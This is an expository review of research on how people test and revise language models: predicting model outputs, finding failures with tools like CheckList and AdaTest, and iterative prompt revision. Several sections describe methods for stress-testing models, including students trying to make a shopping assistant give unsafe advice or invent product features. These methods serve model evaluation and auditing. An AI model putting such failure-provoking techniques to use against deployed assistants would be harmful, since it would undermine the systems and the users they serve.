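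The prediction score averages the guesses for all 30 reviews, including the first ones, which people made when they had hardly seen the model at work. A group that started at 50% and improved steadily to 64% would also have averaged 57%, so the published average doesn't show whether people learned to predict the model.

Hase and Bansal tested people who could not query the model, so their experiment seems to provide the missing half of the comparison. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. For the text task, a neural network labelled film reviews as positive or negative. In the forward test, participants studied 16 reviews with the correct labels and the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new reviews without looking back. They then studied the same 16 reviews with explanations and repeated the predictions.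 The counterfactual test also compared predictions before and after explanations, but participants predicted the model's output on edited versions of reviews they could see.

Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted 62.67% of the text model's outputs across both tests. The table shows how much each type of explanation changed that percentage.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Change in points | Margin of error |
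|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for five words | +0.99 | ±9.6 |
| Anchor | Words whose presence makes the same prediction very likely | +1.71 | ±9.4 |
| Prototype | A similar review from the training data, with its influence on the prediction | +3.68 | ±9.7 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that ends with a different prediction | −1.93 | ±13.3 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | +3.80 | ±11.1 |

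None of these changes was statistically significant, though the margins of error are wide enough to include a useful gain. On a second task, which used records of people's incomes instead of text, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 points. Each record has only a few named features, so people have much less to add up than they do with a sentence.

Of the five methods, the decision-boundary method is closest to what-if exploration, but a program chose the edits. The program tried 10,000 altered versions of a review, picked one that flipped the prediction with as few changes as possible, and showed the steps leading to it. For "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model rated positive, the program produced "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which the model rated negative. Participants then had to predict the model's answer when "bittersweet"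 became "teary" and "rich with human events" became "vibrant with devoid events". The answer was negative, but only 7 of 13 responses given after explanations of any kind were correct. Hase and Bansal note that it is hard to tell whether the program's sentence resembles the new one in the ways that affect the model's prediction. People who make their own edits face the same difficulty.

Comparing the two experiments can't show the effect of editing. Hase and Bansal's participants, who couldn't query the model, predicted outputs correctly more often than Arora's, who had live feedback, but the tasks, models and participants all differed. Film reviews are also much easier for people to judge than fake hotel reviews, though Hase and Bansal allowed for this by using equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions.

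Forgetting is unlikely to be the whole reason that explanations of single predictions fail to help people predict a model. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember in the forward test what they had learned from the 16 examples. Arora and colleagues mixed test reviews in with training reviews to reduce this problem, and explanations still didn't improve predictions.

### What people learn by using current language models

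No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether editing prompts makes people better at predicting a current language model's answers. For example, Hong and Roth had people predict GPT-4's answers to edited questions, but the participants didn't choose the edits. Other recent experiments show what people believe about a model before they test it and what they learn from feedback.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports an experiment in which 300 people in the United States made nine economic choices, such as how much of 100 tokens to give a stranger or how much to bet on a risky gamble. The same people then predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10% of its average choice. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals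 also tended to expect the model to choose as they had.

He and colleagues describe a person's guess about the model with a formula that can be written as

guess = A + ρ(own choice − A) + r(M − A)

where A is the average human choice and M is the model's choice. Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1, so her guess equals M. A person with ρ above 0 projects her own preferences onto the model, and one with r below 1 underestimates how far it differs from people in general. The data showed both errors.

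People who reported more experience with generative AI were no more accurate. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people learn to predict a model simply by using it, because ordinary chats rarely reveal how a model divides money with strangers, and the participants received no feedback during the experiment. By contrast, an employee who reruns a prompt with different stakes sees how the model responds, which ought to correct her guesses for similar prompts. GPT-4o is also an old model. He and colleagues expect that newer models may behave more as people assume, but they think the tendency to project one's own preferences is more likely to persist.

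Seeing a few answers may not correct such beliefs, because people have to decide what those answers imply about other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people use one observed answer to predict whether a model will get another question right. He and colleagues, summarizing that work, report that people do this well when the answers come from a person but poorly when they come from a language model. A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easier one of the same kind, but a model may not. The original paper also shows that a model that is better on every question can produce worse results in use if people's expectations lead them to give it the wrong questions.

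People do learn from feedback when the thing to be learned is simpler. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that repeated experience taught participants how to interpret an AI's statements of confidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), feedback also helped people adjust how much they relied on a language model's advice, though they were slow to stop relying on it. Their reliance fell to a level indistinguishable from chance only when they had been very confident of their own answer and the feedback showed that the model was consistently unhelpful. In both experiments, people learned roughly how far to trust an AI, which is much less than learning to predict its answers.

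Hands-on tools for current models have so far produced more exploration than measurable learning. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) let people without a technical background edit a model's internal state as well as its prompt. A user could run a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, copy part of the model's internal state into a run about the Colosseum, and see the predicted city change from Rome to Paris. In a study, 21 of the 32 participants who used PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used an existing teaching tool. The comparison of what the two groups knew afterwards was inconclusive.

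Lincroft and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that came closer to ordinary what-if editing. Participants hid a word in a sentence, changed the words around it, and watched how a language model's suggestions for the hidden word changed. Their scores on questions about language models fell. Scores also fell among people who read a static version or had no tutorial, so the editing probably didn't cause the drop.

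Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who explored Llama-3.1-8B with their own prompts. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting. One student looked for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw that several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, while the final layer's top prediction was presumably the start of "copilot". The student didn't know how to draw a firm conclusion about the model's general behaviour from this. Another student produced so many variants of a prompt that there were too many graphs to look at.

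## Whether exploration finds more failures

Someone who can't predict a model's behavior may still be good at catching its mistakes, and almost anyone who edits prompts for an hour will find a few. A company needs to know whether a method for choosing edits helps a person find more failures, or more serious ones, than they would by typing whatever came to mind. Most of the evidence comes from a family of tools that began with CheckList in 2020.

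### CheckList's grid

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model can match people on a benchmark and still fail at simple things, because benchmark questions often share the quirks of the model's training data. Their remedy, CheckList, is a grid that the tester fills in. Its rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events, and its columns are types of test, shown here for a model that labels tweets about airlines as positive, negative or neutral.

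| Type of test | What the tester does | Example | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple examples with known answers | "The food is not poor" | It answers "negative" |
| Invariance | Makes an edit that should not change the answer | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | Its answer changes |
| Directional expectation | Makes an edit that should push the answer one way, if at all | Adds "You are lame" | Its answer becomes more positive |

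Invariance and directional tests are counterfactual edits paired with an expectation of how the model's output should change, if at all. They don't require an agreed label for the original tweet. A tester may not know how negative a complaint about a delayed flight is, but she knows that adding an insult shouldn't make it more positive.

The tester can produce many examples quickly by writing a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each blank. Three negations, four verbs and five things make 60 sentences. A small language model can suggest more words.

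The sentiment models that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling at the time failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Swapping one place name for another changed the Google model's answer in about a fifth of tweets. A version of BERT that beat people on a benchmark of duplicate questions treated "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and the same question with "before" as duplicates, and it failed on 98% of such pairs. These failure rates describe older models, but the way of finding the failures may carry over to newer ones.

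Microsoft's sentiment team tried CheckList for about five hours. The team had already tested its model for negation and other known weaknesses, and customers had been reporting errors for years. The team thought of about 30 tests, half of them based on edits, and had time to run about 20. These revealed many bugs the team hadn't known about. But nobody checked what five more hours of the team's usual testing would have found, and CheckList's developers helped write the code.

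Ribeiro and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with 18 people who knew language processing. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test the BERT model that detects duplicate questions. A third got no help, a third got a short list of capabilities, and a third got the list and the templates. All participants rated each failure they found on a scale from 1 (not a bug) through 3 (worth fixing) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use).

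| Average per person | No help | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Total severity | 10.8 | 21.7 | 23.7 |

People rated their own discoveries, but when someone who had written no tests rated them again, the totals were nearly identical.

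Most of the gain came from the list. Adding templates gave people about 40 times as many examples per test but less than one extra serious bug each, a difference that chance could easily produce with six people per group. Both groups with the list found more bugs mainly because they wrote more tests and spread them more widely. The share of tests that exposed a serious bug rose less, from about 38% in the unaided group to 54% with the list and 46% with the list and templates.

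Because time was short, participants in the study wrote only minimum functionality tests and never used the two test types that depend on edits. The study is good evidence for telling people where to look, but it doesn't show whether editing an example works better than writing a new one.

### AdaTest and the climb towards failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, used a language model to write the tests. Their tool, AdaTest, starts from a few examples on one topic, which the target model may well get right. It selects about seven examples, favouring those that the target fails or nearly fails, and prompts GPT-3 to write more of the same kind. GPT-3 writes dozens of suggestions, AdaTest runs them all through the target, and the user reviews only those with the worst results. The suggestions the user keeps go into the next prompt.

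In one session, a user was looking for negative remarks that Microsoft's sentiment model would label positive. She kept these suggestions in turn:

| Sentence | Model's confidence that it is positive |
|---|---|
| "This is not good" | 0% |
| "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | 28% |
| "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | 60% |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | 94% |

The user has to judge each suggestion because GPT-3 is often wrong about the correct answer. For example, it suggested "I'm tired of being silenced" as a sentence that a model shouldn't call negative, and the user rejected it.

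After finding enough failures, a tester can train the target model on them, then test it again because repairs tend to overcorrect. When Ribeiro and Lundberg taught a model that "I am an undocumented new hire" is not negative, it began to call nearly every statement about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". They found this in another round of testing and fixed it with the next repair.

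The claim that AdaTest makes people 5 to 10 times more effective combines results from two experiments with different baselines. The fivefold figure comes from ten specialists who tested Microsoft's sentiment model and GPT-2 with both AdaTest and CheckList. They had eight minutes per task, a set topic and four examples to start from. Ribeiro and Lundberg discarded invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting. AdaTest turned up fewer failures than CheckList in only one case, by a single test.

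CheckList's templates had produced failure rates of only 0% to 4% for the same sentiment model on two of these topics, but the specialists still found many failures. The model classified "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. A template with only past-tense verbs would miss this failure.

The tenfold figure comes from a study in which 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political opinions that Perspective, a program for moderating comments, would score as toxic. They typed their own sentences for five minutes, seeing the score change with every keystroke, and then used AdaTest for ten. Typing freely with instant feedback is close to what supporters of exploration recommend, but people found far fewer failures that way. They always used AdaTest second, after some practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain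 at most a 2.5-fold gain, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as productive.

I think this is the clearest result in the comparison. It is evidence against having people write every variant, because they can judge a sentence much faster than they can write one. It doesn't undermine what-if testing itself, since AdaTest also works by trying variants and watching the output.

### AdaTest++ and the trouble with failures per minute

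AdaTest users can ask for more tests like the ones they have, but they can't describe the tests they want in words. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) added a box for plain-language requests, then watched six researchers who study harm from algorithms use the modified tool on a sentiment classifier.

These experts began with what they knew about language models, such as their trouble with negation and sarcasm. When they found a failure, they guessed its cause and asked for tests of that guess. One expert saw the classifier label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that a cheerful first half outweighed a sad second half. Rastogi and colleagues based five fill-in-the-blank prompts on these habits. One prompt asks for tests in a chosen style about a chosen subject, another for sentences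 that fit a pattern, and another for a list of topics to explore.

Six practitioners from a technology company then used the new version, AdaTest++, for 30 minutes each. Three looked for bias about people's identity in Microsoft's sentiment classifier, and three looked for false answers from a GPT-3 question-answering bot.

| | Sentiment classifier | GPT-3 bot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures saved per person | 27.6 | 19.6 |
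| Correct answers saved per person | 24 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "not sure" per person | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Share of failures from tests the language model wrote | 80% | 64% |

The last row understates what people contributed, because they had often told the language model what to write. People also edited by hand. One person suspected the bot was bad at arithmetic and kept adding "+ 5" to the same sum until the bot gave a wrong answer.

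Rastogi and colleagues report 0.83 failures a minute, and cite 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest. They call the rates comparable, but add that people in the earlier studies had an easier job, with a set topic and starting examples. The figures can't rank the tools, for a reason that a simple formula makes plain:

failures per minute = tests per minute × share of tests that the model fails

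A tool can affect both terms, but the second also depends on the target model and the task. If the shop-equipment company bought a sorter that made half as many errors, the same employee using the same tool would find roughly half as many failures a minute, and the tool would look half as good because the model had improved.

The rates do vary in this way. For AdaTest++ alone, the rates calculated from the table are 0.92 failures a minute for the classifier and 0.65 for the bot. *Beyond Testers' Biases* rebuilt AdaTest and had people test how well ChatGPT could tell whether a statement supports feminism or action on climate change. They found 0.44 failures a minute, below the range Rastogi and colleagues cite for AdaTest.

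Studies also count different things. In the 2020 CheckList experiment, people with the full tool found 6.2 serious bugs in two hours, or 0.05 a minute. This rate isn't comparable with 0.83, because each of those bugs was a whole test with about 200 examples, whereas an AdaTest failure is one sentence. Only a comparison on the same model and task, such as those Ribeiro and Lundberg ran, can show which tool finds more. No study has compared AdaTest++ with AdaTest in this way.

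### One fault, counted many times

Even a fair comparison may reward a method for finding the same fault many times. AdaTest feeds the worst failures back into the prompt, so it is bound to produce more like them. It found that Microsoft's classifier gave negative labels to "I am a racial minority", "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing". These could be separate faults, or they could all come from a single tendency to label any mention of hardship as negative.

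One way to find out is to repair some failures and see which others disappear. Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) did something close to this with an offensive-content detector at Microsoft in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*. Five people, working separately from the same written guidelines, each made a set of CheckList templates. The researchers then retrained the detector on part of the first person's examples and tested it on the rest and on everyone else's.

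| Author of the test set | Failure rate before | After retraining on the first person's examples |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 38% | 4% |
| Second | 20% | 13% |
| Third | 28% | 6% |
| Fourth | 26% | 19% |
| Fifth | 34% | 14% |

One round of retraining fixed nearly all of the thousands of failing sentences in the first person's set, so they can't have been thousands of separate problems. The fall to 4% overstates the repair a little, because the held-back sentences came from the same templates. The other sets overlap partially, since most of the third person's failures disappeared but most of the fourth person's remained. In another run, retraining on the third person's examples lowered the fourth's failure rate by only 0.24 points.

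In the middle column, the same model, tested against the same guidelines, failed 20% to 38% of the time depending on who wrote the tests. A failure rate from hand-picked tests therefore depends on the tester as well as the model, and it isn't an estimate of how often customers will see an error.

Designers of these tools have partial replies. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates, which deals with sentences that differ by a word but not with differently worded examples of the same fault. They also had one bilingual speaker look for wrong genders in translations, with and without AdaTest. She found 32 errors with it and four without, and her tests were more varied with it, covering 30 subjects and 27 predicates instead of 15 and 11. In *AdaT²*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a program that tests customer-service agents automatically. They count how many distinct policy rules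 the tests reach and how many deliberately planted faults they catch. The program caught all eight planted faults in an airline agent and four of eight in a retail agent.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

Bugs in ordinary software usually violate a specification, but a language model's task often has no precise one, so it can be unclear whether an output is a failure. For example, the GPT-3 bot said the best band was probably Radiohead. Rastogi and colleagues list this as a possible harm because the bot may favour Western culture, but other people would call it a harmless opinion. Participants were also unsure what to do with "She is an illegal immigrant", which the classifier had labelled negative.

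An edit doesn't always show whether the model has failed. One tester changed "wealthy" to "poor" in "He was born into a wealthy family", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. This is a fair reading if the label is meant to describe the man's luck, but a bias if it is meant to describe the writer's attitude.

The "not sure" button at least keeps such cases out of the count, and many of them together may show that the company needs to define the task better. Independent raters can help too, as they did with CheckList's severity scores. But people are limited in how well they can test on behalf of a group they don't belong to. When Ribeiro and Lundberg asked progressives to write acceptable conservative opinions, and conservatives to write acceptable progressive ones, raters from the group being written for accepted only half as many as when people wrote for their own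 side.

### Testers who look where they already suspect

Several AdaTest++ users looked for evidence of failures they already suspected. One asked the language model for sentences showing bias against Mormons but never for neutral sentences about Mormons, so he couldn't tell whether the classifier was reacting to the bias or to the religion. Two others, convinced that the bot couldn't do arithmetic, didn't save the sums it got right. The Errudite paper had warned about this habit of collecting only errors.

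*Beyond Testers' Biases* tested one remedy, suggesting new subjects, with 20 graduate students. All of them used the rebuilt AdaTest, and for half the session they also had Weaver, the study's tool for listing related concepts. With Weaver, they identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, spanning 47.7% more clusters of similar ideas. Without it, they tended to keep refining the concepts they already had.

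People found an average of about 11 failures in 25 minutes, with or without Weaver. The researchers expect that people using Weaver would find more in a longer session, once those without it ran out of ideas. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it. Weaver also led people to overlook some topics. Those who used it rarely thought of testing statements about women in science and engineering, while those without it often did.

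### Students against a shopping agent

The newest study of human testers is *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, run in February 2026. In it, 71 students tried to make a shopping assistant give unsafe advice, invent a product's features, or fail in other ways. The assistant ran on Gemini 2.5, a model from 2025. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help, in random order. The AI tools suggested messages, flagged possible failures, and drafted the report.

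| | Alone | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that caused a failure, in the student's judgement | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Kinds of strategy tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Replies rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |

This looks like strong support for guided testing on a fairly recent model, although 35 of the 71 students found no failures with or without suggestions. Between them, the students had already tried every kind of strategy and looked for every type of failure without help, so the suggestions mainly led more students to use approaches that others had already tried. The suggestions also narrowed some students' thinking. One student noticed that after she used a few, her own messages began to follow the same style.

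The result is hard to interpret because the detector may have changed what students called a failure. Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when they had AI help, against 4.4% when they worked alone. Students may have learned from the suggestions, or the detector's flags may have led them to count replies they would otherwise have let pass. The detector flagged 89% of all replies, and students nearly always recorded the same category of failure as it did. They rated 133 replies as high or critical severity but counted only 51 as successes, so many of the severity ratings may have come from the detector. The researchers suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. Until someone does that, the threefold gain is an upper estimate of how much better the students became at provoking failures.

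### Whether the failures are worth finding

A fault matters if fixing it improves the model on inputs that weren't written to break it. The best evidence of such improvement comes from a team building a model to spot tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already found bugs with CheckList and written extra training data with GPT-3. Two members then used AdaTest for an hour and found many new bugs, including some they thought they had fixed, and one spent about three more hours fixing bugs. Ribeiro and Lundberg tested the repairs on sentences from two new sources, using the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the real tasks and raises few false alarms.

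| Training data | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| With the team's earlier GPT-3 examples | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| With AdaTest examples | 77.3 | 76.5 |

Not every repair generalises like this. In another experiment, Ribeiro and Lundberg took a model that detects duplicate questions and trained it on six topics it had failed. Its accuracy on a harder outside test rose from 44% to 54% with AdaTest's examples but fell to 33% with CheckList's, apparently because CheckList's templates had taught it new shortcuts. About 250 AdaTest examples also did better than thousands of edits from Polyjuice.

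The serious failures that a search finds may also be ones that testers already know about. *STELLAR* (2026) describes an automated search for failures in a navigation assistant. An engineer with seven years' experience of testing such systems judged most of the failures to be severe, but only two of the types were new to him. The search confirmed that known problems were still there, which is useful, but less useful than finding as many new ones.

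The four industry practitioners who reviewed the students' reports on the shopping agent disagreed on which failures to tackle first. One would escalate anything involving privacy or fairness, however rare. Another looked at severity before frequency, and a third started with the most common type and asked whether the model was at fault or the company had left out a filter. One of them also wanted to replay the exact conversation after a fix to see whether the assistant still failed.

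## Whether trial-and-error prompting improves task results

Once a company has chosen which failures to tackle, the easiest fix to try is rewording the prompt. The employee at the shop-equipment company might add "Judge the problem, not the customer's tone", check the new labels, and reword the prompt again if she disagrees with any. Many people work with chatbots this way. Each round shows her mistakes she can correct, but a sentence that fixes the label on one message can make the labels wrong on others she isn't looking at.

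### Rating tweets without an answer key

*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) measured whether a series of such revisions improves results. Twenty people, nearly all of them graduate students, had GPT-4o rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale. The ratings were supposed to match each person's own judgement, so there was no shared answer key. Participants described the task in a spreadsheet, wrote rules for each rating, and could add example tweets with the ratings they wanted. GPT-4o then rated a batch of tweets, and participants reviewed the results and revised the prompt. Everyone did this at least four times.

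Afterwards, each person rated 50 other tweets by hand. The researchers ran every version of the person's prompt on these 50 and counted how often GPT-4o gave exactly the same rating as the person.

Average accuracy went from 0.542 with the first prompt to 0.553 after four revisions, a gain of about half a tweet on a test of 50. Accuracy rose for nine people, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. A second measure, which penalises large misses more than small ones, got slightly worse.

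The results would look much like this if the revisions had made no real difference and changes in wording had just altered the outcome for a few tweets, for better or worse. The study is therefore better evidence that revising didn't help than that it did harm. The participants thought it had helped, rating the tool 6.4 out of 7 for improving their prompts.

He and colleagues also varied how many tweets people saw in each round and whether GPT-4o explained its ratings. Each participant appears twice in this table, once for each comparison.

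| Group | People | Accuracy, first prompt | Accuracy after four revisions | People who improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tweets per round | 10 | 0.520 | 0.536 | 6 |
| 10 tweets per round | 10 | 0.564 | 0.570 | 3 |
| With explanations | 8 | 0.590 | 0.563 | 2 |
| Without explanations | 12 | 0.510 | 0.547 | 7 |

Automatic optimisation did no better. The researchers gave the participants' materials to DSPy, a program that adjusts prompts to raise their score on labelled examples. It can rewrite the instructions, choose and generate examples, or do both. Participants had each supplied about 11 examples on average by the end of a session. DSPy's four methods scored between 0.528 and 0.535, compared with 0.546 for the participants' own final prompts. DSPy's documentation recommends at least 300 labelled examples for the method that changes both instructions and examples, so the optimiser had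 very little data to work with in this test.

### Small groups and late labels

The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. If chance alone had decided which nine people improved, the group with explanations would have included two or fewer of them about 16% of the time, and the group with ten tweets would have included three or fewer about 18% of the time. He et al. found a significant upward trend in accuracy among people without explanations (p = 0.027), but they tested eight trends, and this one would not be significant after correcting for that many tests.

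A change to the groups also weakens the comparison of explanations. The researchers originally assigned explanations to ten people, but moved two of them into the group without explanations because one switched the explanations off after the first round and the other never used them. People who ignore explanations may trust their own judgement more, so the groups were no longer fully random. The move could also greatly affect the result. If both people improved, then 4 of the 10 people originally assigned explanations improved, compared with 5 of the 10 others. If neither did, the figures are 2 of 10 and 7 of 10.

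The groups also began eight points apart. He and colleagues point out that participants wrote their first prompts before they saw any explanations, so the explanations can't have improved those prompts. However, the labels used to score the first prompts came from the end of the session. If the explanations had by then moved participants' judgements closer to GPT-4o's, all their prompts would score higher against those labels, including the first. The early lead may therefore be due to chance, or partly to the explanations. If it was chance, some of the later decline is probably regression to the mean.

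There is some evidence that the explanations did change people's judgement. He and colleagues measured how far participants agreed with one another using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tweets that two people rate the same, and pₑ is the share they would rate the same by chance, given how often each of them uses each rating. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The average was 0.333 between people who had seen explanations and 0.193 between people who had not. Those who had seen explanations also changed their rules less between rounds. Perhaps they changed their minds instead of the prompt when GPT-4o gave a reason for a rating they disagreed with. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) similarly reports that crowdworkers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task shifted towards a language model's suggestions.

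The kappa figures compare people with one another and not with GPT-4o, so they are only indirect evidence that the model influenced people's labels. People may also be right to change their minds, since an explanation might point out sarcasm they had missed. To tell whether people had learned something or simply deferred to the model, the researchers would have needed labels from before the session as well as after it. They left the labelling until the end so that early labels would not tie people to their first ideas. They now think the drawbacks of this choice may outweigh the benefits, and recommend labelling 50 to 100 items before writing a prompt.

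### What people gain from seeing the target

That advice goes beyond what the experiment tested, because no participant had such labels. In an earlier study by Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, 37 non-programmers first marked 100 YouTube comments as "keep" or "remove". They then had 15 minutes to write prompts for a filter that would make the same choices. They could see what the filter did with other comments, but they saw its performance on their own 100 only when the time was up.

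On average, the filters reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes and then levelled off. Participants tended to add new kinds of comments to remove. They seldom made their existing descriptions more precise, which many found harder. So writing labels beforehand doesn't by itself keep revisions productive. Participants may need to check each revision against the labels, though the filters may already have been close to the best that prompting could achieve.

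People seem to do better when they can see what they are aiming for. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture in ten attempts with an image generator, either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. The target stayed on the screen beside their results. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to it, but running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of the improvement. The rest came from the different prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3, which were 24% longer on average.

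A third group also used DALL-E 3, but GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. This removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, because GPT-4 often added details that people hadn't asked for or subtly changed the prompt's meaning. GPT-4 had only the prompt to work from, so unlike the participants, it couldn't compare each result with the target.

The effect was small, since even the full advantage of DALL-E 3 was only 0.19 standard deviations. The split also compares different groups of people, so it doesn't show how much each person improved from the first attempt to the tenth. *ArtWhisperer* (2023) found that individual revisions in a similar task raised the score only 48.6% of the time.

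### Why hit-and-miss revisions can still pay off

Trial and error can work even if only about half of all revisions help, as long as the person can tell which versions are better and so can go back to the best one.

Suppose the employee writes five prompts whose true accuracies scatter at random around the same average, with a standard deviation σ of five percentage points. Her last prompt will on average be no better than her first. But the best of five random draws lies about 1.16 standard deviations above the average, so if she knew the true accuracies and kept the best prompt, she would gain about 5.8 points. In practice she has to estimate each accuracy from a limited number of labelled messages. If the estimate has a standard error of e, her expected gain is roughly

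gain ≈ 1.16 × σ² / √(σ² + e²)

When accuracy is near 55%, as in the tweet study, the standard error is about 11 points with 20 labelled messages, 7 with 50 and 3.5 with 200. The expected gains are then 2.4, 3.4 and 4.8 points. (The formula treats the errors for different prompts as independent. Testing every prompt on the same messages usually does somewhat better, because a hard message counts against all of them.)

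A user could find a better prompt by trial and error without understanding why it works better, so people who can't predict a model's behavior may still get better results from it.

### PromptAid and its 20 news items

*PromptAid* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2023) is a tool that helps people revise prompts by suggesting replacement words, paraphrases of the whole prompt, and worked examples to add. It shows each new version on a chart with its accuracy on 20 labelled items. The target models were RoBERTa and GPT-2, both from 2019, and the main task was to sort news stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology.

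In a worked example, a fictional user called Gary starts with the prompt "What label best describes this news article?", which gets 60% of the items right. Changing "label" to "topic" raises accuracy to 70%, and a suggested paraphrase, "Which term accurately categorizes this current news report?", raises it to 80%. In the researchers' own tests, adding examples raised accuracy by about 35%, paraphrasing by about 20% and changing a keyword by about 10%.

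Each of Gary's steps is a gain of two news items out of 20. If ten rewordings all have a true accuracy of 60% and make their errors independently, the chance that at least one scores 80% or more on 20 items is about 41%. A user who picks the highest-scoring prompt on the chart is therefore selecting partly for luck, much as a person who reruns a prompt only a few times can mistake noise for an effect.

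The remedy is to hold back some labelled items, as when testing hypotheses. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends separating exploration, prompt selection and final evaluation. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) adds that later versions can be worse than earlier ones, so researchers should choose the version that does best on held-out labels rather than assume the latest is best.

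PromptAid's largest gain has a more basic flaw, which is that the program used each news item's correct topic to choose examples for it. Whenever it added more than one example, exactly one came from that topic. In the second worked case, where adding examples raised GPT-2's accuracy from 50% to 80%, each item came with two examples, so a model that copied one of their topics at random would have scored 50% on a task with four options. The program also tried different numbers of examples and kept the number that scored best. A user sorting new articles wouldn't have the correct topics, so she shouldn't expect a gain of this size.

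The user study of PromptAid doesn't settle whether people get better results with the tool. Ten computer science students improved prompts with PromptAid and with a plain interface that lacked suggestions and accuracy scores. They found PromptAid significantly less demanding and were more confident in their final prompts. Mishra and colleagues also write that the students reached better-performing prompts with it, but they don't report the accuracy of each person's final prompt. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the suggestions.

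### Twelve rounds of "improve it"

People often revise an answer by asking the model to make it better. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, automated this for 12 turns with four models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A script repeated the same request every turn, either a vague one, such as "refine it", or a specific one, such as a request for faster code. The models worked on 50 tasks in each of three areas: scientific ideas, programming and difficult mathematics.

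The programs usually got worse. When the prompts asked for speed, Claude's code passed the tests on 90% of tasks at the first turn, but pass rates for the stronger models often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. When the requests were vague, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length.

Ordinary revision is less risky than these results suggest. In a normal chat, the original task stays in the conversation, but after the first turn this script showed the model only its previous answer and the request to improve it. A programmer who kept rewriting code without knowing its purpose would probably break it too.

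In mathematics, most of the new correct answers came late. Asking the models to elaborate on each step worked best, with final accuracies of 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's score is surprising because it is a much smaller model and the problems were chosen for their difficulty. Asking for a different method mostly left accuracy below 20%. A Gemini model marked the answers against the reference solutions, and it may have marked long answers too leniently.

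Javaji and colleagues conclude that programmers should stop or start again if the first few turns don't produce working code. A person can follow this advice only if she can test the code. If she had tested it, she would have kept Claude's first answer.

Revision remains unreliable with newer models. In *RLPE* (2026), language models gained little from revising their own prompts, even when they received records of how those prompts had performed.

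### Understanding the tool and missing its errors

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people supervise a system better when they know how it works. In the study, 48 people wrote a cover letter with help from GPT-3.5. Half watched a video on how to use the writing assistant, and half watched a longer one that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar error in two of every five suggestions.

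The second group understood the assistant better, but their letters contained more errors. This group accepted about 3.3 faulty suggestions per 300 words, compared with 1.8 in the other group (p = 0.015). Rismani and colleagues suggest that knowing how the assistant worked may have made people trust it too much.

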